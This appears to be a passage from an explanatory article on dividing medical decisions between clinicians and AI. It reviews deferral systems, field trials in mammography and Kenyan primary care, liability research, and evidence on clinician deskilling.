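The physician and the AI are both well calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom the physician gives a 90% chance of disease, 90 have it, and of the 100 given a 40% chance, 40 have it. The same is true of the AI. If each answers "yes" above 50%, each is right about 150 of the 200 patients, or 75%. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following the more confident one gives the right answer for only 140 patients, or 70%, which is worse than following either one alone.

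*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers fixed rules that combine the participants' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. A rule counts as reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate participant, whatever the cases are like. Every reliable rule is "non-collaborative", meaning it essentially always follows the same participant.

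The theorem allows an arrangement in which one participant steps in only on obvious cases. A probability close to 0% or 100% does not by itself make a case obvious in this sense. Collaboration can also succeed when more is known about how the participants' errors are related. A hospital that wants to divide cases between its physicians and its AI needs a record of how both performed on the same patients.

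### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists call the use of such records "learning to defer". They train a program on past cases that include the AI's output, the clinician's decision and the correct answer. The program learns when to accept the AI's answer and when to leave the case to a clinician.

One medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research and several healthcare organizations. CoDoC works alongside an existing image classifier and relies on the classifier's confidence score, without examining the images itself.

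Suppose that among past mammograms with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the classifier was right 90% of the time and clinicians were right 94% of the time. CoDoC would defer new mammograms in that range to clinicians. If the classifier did better on scores below 0.1, CoDoC would accept its answer there. Clinicians can also do better on scores near 0 or 1, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a certain kind of image. CoDoC can defer cases in those ranges, while a rule that simply trusts confidence would accept the classifier's answer.

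Google DeepMind tried CoDoC on stored mammograms from Britain, where two readers normally examine each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing any more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

Google DeepMind describes these settings as hypothetical. The clinicians made their decisions during ordinary screening, when they read every mammogram. The calculation assumes they would make the same decisions if they saw only the third or so that were difficult for the AI. Agarwal and colleagues' policy for chest X-rays depends on the same assumption.

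### Whether people try less hard

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how an AI affects people's effort, then used new participants to test ways of dividing the work. The participants were American adults recruited online, not physicians. They judged whether factual statements were true or false and could look things up. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

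In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. But they would have done better on the cases where the AI was confident if they had just followed it. They did better than the AI on uncertain cases, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a 50% chance.

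The researchers used these results to design several policies and predict their accuracy. In the second stage, new participants worked under each policy. The policies with automation gave the AI every statement on which it was fairly confident, with a probability below about a third or above about two thirds.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
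| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Assisted people did worse than the AI alone, as in many of the medical experiments. Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat both, so the combined system achieved complementarity. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. These results match the calculation for chest X-rays, but here the researchers also put the policy into practice.

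The researchers estimate that the loss of effort barely reduced the quality of the participants' own information. Most of the accuracy that assisted participants lost came from overconfidence in what they knew or had found, and little came from distrust of the AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be more suspicious of outside advice.

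The effect on effort may not carry over to physicians either. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took slightly longer when they saw the AI's predictions. Physicians are also responsible for the result, whereas the fact-checkers risked losing a 35-cent bonus on each statement.

A stronger AI leaves less for people to add. In August 2026, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but it would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. People would still be slightly more accurate than the AI on those statements, but there would be few statements on which they were much more accurate.

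### The case for separate roles

In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they reasoned that giving radiologists and AI different tasks or cases would avoid both automation neglect and automation bias.

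In their "case allocation model", the complexity and clarity of each case determine whether the AI, a radiologist, or both handle it. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers this the most promising approach. Some breast screening programs already use AI scores to decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram.

The proposal draws on the same experiment as Agarwal and colleagues' rule, so it is not independent evidence for the rule. Rajpurkar also has reservations about how soon the proposal could work. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*, he calls for new ways of certifying AI systems, perhaps through independent bodies. He and Topol are waiting for a general medical AI that can handle the range of tasks a senior resident does, which Rajpurkar says does not exist yet.

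### Errors that nobody sees

The most serious objection to delegation is that no physician would catch the AI's confident mistakes. A hospital might take 50,000 X-rays a year and let an AI decide the 30,000 it is confident about. If the AI is right about 98% of those, it makes 600 errors that nobody reviews.

A physician's review might not lower the total number of errors, because wrongly overriding just over 1% of the AI's correct answers would cancel out the benefit of correcting half of its errors.

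How the mistakes are distributed matters as well as the total. Different radiologists make partly different mistakes, while a single AI can make the same mistake about every patient of a certain kind. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the AI could become less accurate without becoming less confident. If no physician looks at those images, the hospital might not find out until patients come back sicker.

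Having radiologists read a random 5% of the automated cases, or 1,500 a year, would help detect a rise in the AI's error rate. The sample would contain about 30 errors, or about 60 if the error rate doubled. Radiologists wouldn't catch all of them, but a change of that size should be noticeable. The checks would also show how well radiologists read cases they no longer normally see, which a hospital needs to know to keep its rule for dividing cases up to date.

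### When only hard cases are left

Delegating the clear cases to the AI also leaves radiologists with only the unclear ones. In their main calculation, Agarwal and colleagues assumed that every reading costs $10. The results were similar when they instead used the time that radiologists actually took at each level of the AI's prediction. But those radiologists were reading a mixture of easy and hard cases, so the data don't measure how tired or careless people become when every case is hard.

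Disease also becomes more common among the cases left to radiologists. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and the AI handles 500 patients, 10 of whom have it. Of the 500 who go to radiologists, 140 have it, so the rate rises from 15% to 28%. A radiologist who still expects the old rate may miss findings, and one who assumes every case they receive is suspicious may raise too many false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that delegation could change what radiologists expect, and they leave the question to future work.

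Delegation is also harder for the open-ended tasks that physicians give language models. A chest X-ray classifier outputs a probability for one finding, and a rule can use that probability to assign the case to the physician or the AI. A treatment plan contains many decisions, and an AI may be right about the drug but wrong about the follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

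## What happens with real patients

In most of the experiments so far, somebody had questioned and examined the patient before the physician or the AI saw the case. In a clinic, the clinician does this and decides what to write down. An AI that reads the record has only those notes, which may omit a symptom that nobody asked about. The clinician also notices things that seldom reach the record, such as how ill a patient looks or whether they are likely to come back, and can change the treatment if the first one fails.

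Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, described one such visit in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. An AI tool that checks her notes flagged his fast heart rate and told her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A vignette would probably have included the heart sound in the examination findings, so it would not have tested whether the clinician thought to listen.

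### Why few field studies score the AI alone

To measure how patients fare under the AI alone, researchers would have to let it treat them with no clinician able to overrule it. They can record what the AI would have advised, but they can't observe the results of advice nobody followed. Most field studies therefore compare clinicians with and without an AI, which can show whether assistance helps but not whether the team does worse than the AI alone.

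*AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) comes close to comparing physician-AI teams with the AI alone. In video visits for common complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms, an AI suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals, which the physician could view before deciding. According to HealthDay's *AI recommendations more often better quality for virtual care visits*, reviewers rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of 461 visits and the physicians' final decisions in 67.1%. The AI's advice was better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's decision in 11.3%, and the two were equal in the rest.

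This looks like the gap in the vignette trials, but the physicians may never have seen the AI's advice. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care in virtual urgent care*, Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, calls this the study's major uncertainty because physicians had to scroll down to reach the suggestions. The study also excluded visits where the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation, which probably favored the AI. K Health, the company that makes the AI, funded the research.

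### The first wave of mammography software

American radiologists adopted an earlier kind of AI, computer-aided detection (CAD), long before anyone knew whether it helped. CAD marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. By 2015, radiologists used it for most American screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015).

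In 2007, Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues published a study of 43 American facilities, seven of which had started using computer-aided detection (CAD). It covered 429,345 mammograms taken from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. At the facilities that adopted CAD, radiologists found about as many cancers as before (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15) but sent more women for biopsies.

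Only seven facilities used the software, and their radiologists were still new to it. Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues (2015) later studied more than 625,000 digital mammograms, about 496,000 of them read with CAD. The 271 radiologists were no more accurate with the software. They found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread, but no more invasive cancers. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

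Neither study assigned CAD at random, so differences between the facilities or their patients could have affected the results. Pillar reports in HealthManagement that Fenton also suggested digital images might have improved so much that they hid a small benefit of CAD.

A randomized trial of 31,057 women in England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), gave a more favorable result. It compared one radiologist using CAD with the usual two radiologists, and the two arrangements found almost the same number of cancers. The American studies compared radiologists using CAD with radiologists working without it, so the results don't conflict. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, with no second reader for CAD to replace.

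Engineers largely chose the visual features that CAD looked for, and it marked many harmless spots. Newer systems learn from large collections of mammograms and can also score the whole examination, so the American results are poor evidence about the accuracy of current AI. But radiologists still have to decide which marks to believe, and the 2026 Nottingham experiment suggests that a modern system can also lead them to miss cancers it leaves unmarked.

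### AI-supported screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for newer mammography software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk. The mammograms with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, who could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

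Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines them with earlier results from the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

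In a Swedish program, radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening and did 44% less reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Unlike the American facilities that adopted CAD, the program found more cancers without lowering specificity.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But the rates in the table correspond to about 82 women with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported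 screening was not meaningfully worse than double reading on this measure, but it did not establish that it was better.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found about 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The AI group had about 65 more known cancers, although randomization should have made the groups' underlying rates similar. The control group probably had many similar cancers that radiologists would find at a later screening. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the woman. Later screening rounds should help separate the two explanations.

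MASAI tested a whole way of organizing screening, including how cases were sorted, so it can't show how much the AI's marks improved an individual radiologist's reading. It also had no AI-alone group. The trial could have succeeded even if radiologists made poor use of the AI's evidence on the mammograms they read.

### An AI that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 of the clinics. Whenever a clinician finished part of a patient's record, GPT-4o checked it in the background and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal. They had to open and acknowledge a red one, but could then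 continue without changing anything.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 records. During the main study period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

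Penda also ran the tool silently for a comparison group of clinicians, who couldn't see its warnings. When the rollout began, between 35% and 40% of visits in each group ended with a serious, or "red", warning unresolved. Seeing the warnings had made little difference, although Penda's reviewers judged them to be generally good.

Part of the problem was timing. Some clinicians wrote their notes late, and a warning about a drug is hard to act on after the patient has gone to the pharmacy. The AI was also slow to reply at busy times. Penda cut the average wait to less than three seconds and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'.

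The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could be due to chance, to 13%. Because Penda changed the software and the coaching at about the same time, the study can't separate their effects. But it suggests that an organization can get clinicians to discount AI advice less without a more accurate model.

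The physician raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with an unresolved warning (a red signal) for diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended with a green signal. A clinician who followed every warning would therefore have made some unnecessary changes and still missed errors that the AI did not flag.

Physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. They judged care from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the gain may reflect better documentation rather than better care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

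Patients in the AI group did not clearly fare better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered that question. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

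### A larger test of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, with patient outcomes as the main measure. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because symptoms had not resolved.

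Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjustment for differences among clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the AI group. The adjusted estimate is better, but it is still consistent with no benefit.

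Failures were so rare that only a very large trial could have found a modest effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that such a trial would need about 139,000 patients, Michigan Public reports. The notes did improve when clinicians had AI. The odds that reviewers rated a diagnosis appropriate were 1.7 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan rose by about as much.

The trial also shows how clinicians responded to serious warnings without extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%. They judged from written records, so they may not have known about a medicine shortage or a patient who refused a test,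 but such reasons are unlikely to explain most of the remaining 71.6%.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes an emergency department study of a system that physicians had to open themselves, unlike AI Consult, which appeared automatically. Experts considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but physicians' use fell from 68% to 30% over the four-week study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a physician with a two-in-three chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a one-in-three chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the hourly decline to fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later in a shift. Vignette trials, which give physicians an hour in a quiet room, can't detect a decline in use over a shift.

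### Certified software that saved time

A product can pass regulators' checks without making physicians more accurate. The ALLIANCE trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) tested Prof. Valmed, the language model that European regulators cleared for diagnosis and that hospitals can already buy. The trial used written cases, so it does not show how the software works with patients.

The researchers recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and asked them to diagnose three difficult cases. Half could use Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except language models, according to the trial registration on Syfrah.

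Physicians with Prof. Valmed named the correct diagnosis as the most likely one 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the control group. They took 94 seconds per case, while the control group took 206. Before using any help, the two groups had scored 22.2% and 23.3%, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Without a control group, the 11-point gain would have looked like an effect of the software, but physicians using ordinary references improved by about as much.

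The software alone also scored 33.3%, according to MedPage Today. It therefore had no advantage on these cases over physicians with other references, so the physicians in this trial didn't waste a large AI advantage. The researchers found that physicians over-relied on the software more often than they under-relied on it. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. Three cases are too few to establish the software's accuracy in rheumatology generally.

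The time saved may not carry over to a clinic either. In ALLIANCE, the whole task was reading about a case and looking things up, but a clinician also has to talk to and examine the patient. In the 2025 Penda study, the AI made visits longer.

### Legal responsibility

Physicians who treat real patients can be sued, which may change how much weight they give the AI. US courts generally ask whether a physician met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argue that this rule encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway.

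Suppose an AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug for a patient. If the patient gets worse, a physician who gave the usual dose has a good legal defense, while one who followed the AI has to explain why they departed from normal practice. Keeping to usual care can therefore be legally safer for the physician even when the AI's advice is better for patients on average. If AI-guided treatment becomes the standard of care, following the AI will be the safer choice.

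Jurors may not reason as this argument assumes. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient had been harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Accepting advice to give standard care offered some protection from liability. But when the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not clearly protect physicians more than accepting it.

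In an experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Radiologists who worry about liability might therefore follow more of the AI's warnings, including false ones.

These experiments used short written scenarios, and their participants did not deliberate as a jury would. The experiments measured how people judge physicians, not whether fear of a lawsuit changes what physicians do. Physicians in the GPT-4 trials could not be sued because the patients were invented, so liability can explain those results only if the physicians brought cautious habits from their regular practice.

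### Loss of skill

Physicians can check an AI's work only if they can still recognize its errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The study included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

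This is a large drop, and it occurred within about three months among experienced doctors. They may have come to depend on the AI's highlights and searched less carefully without them. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The doctors performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, and the heavier workload might have made them less thorough. With only 19 doctors, a few could have considerably influenced the result.

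Even a modest loss of skill would make it harder for a team to beat the AI. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate and a physician corrects half of its errors. The team does worse than the AI alone if the physician also changes more than 5.6% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. If the physician came to correct only 40% of the errors, that limit would fall to 4.4%. The loss of skill would matter most when the AI is unavailable or begins to fail, because the hospital then depends on its physicians.

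Some lost skills may not be worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a November 2026 discussion in which the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He said that surgeons can now handle many of those complications without opening it. This example applies less well to diagnosis, where the physician needs the old skill to judge whether the new tool is right.

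Clinicians may also learn from AI. In the 2025 Penda study, the share of visits with a red warning on the first check of the notes fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, but not among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common errors before the AI pointed them out. But the clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a warning. They also still had the tool, so the study can't show whether the improvement would last without it, the situation the colonoscopy study examined.
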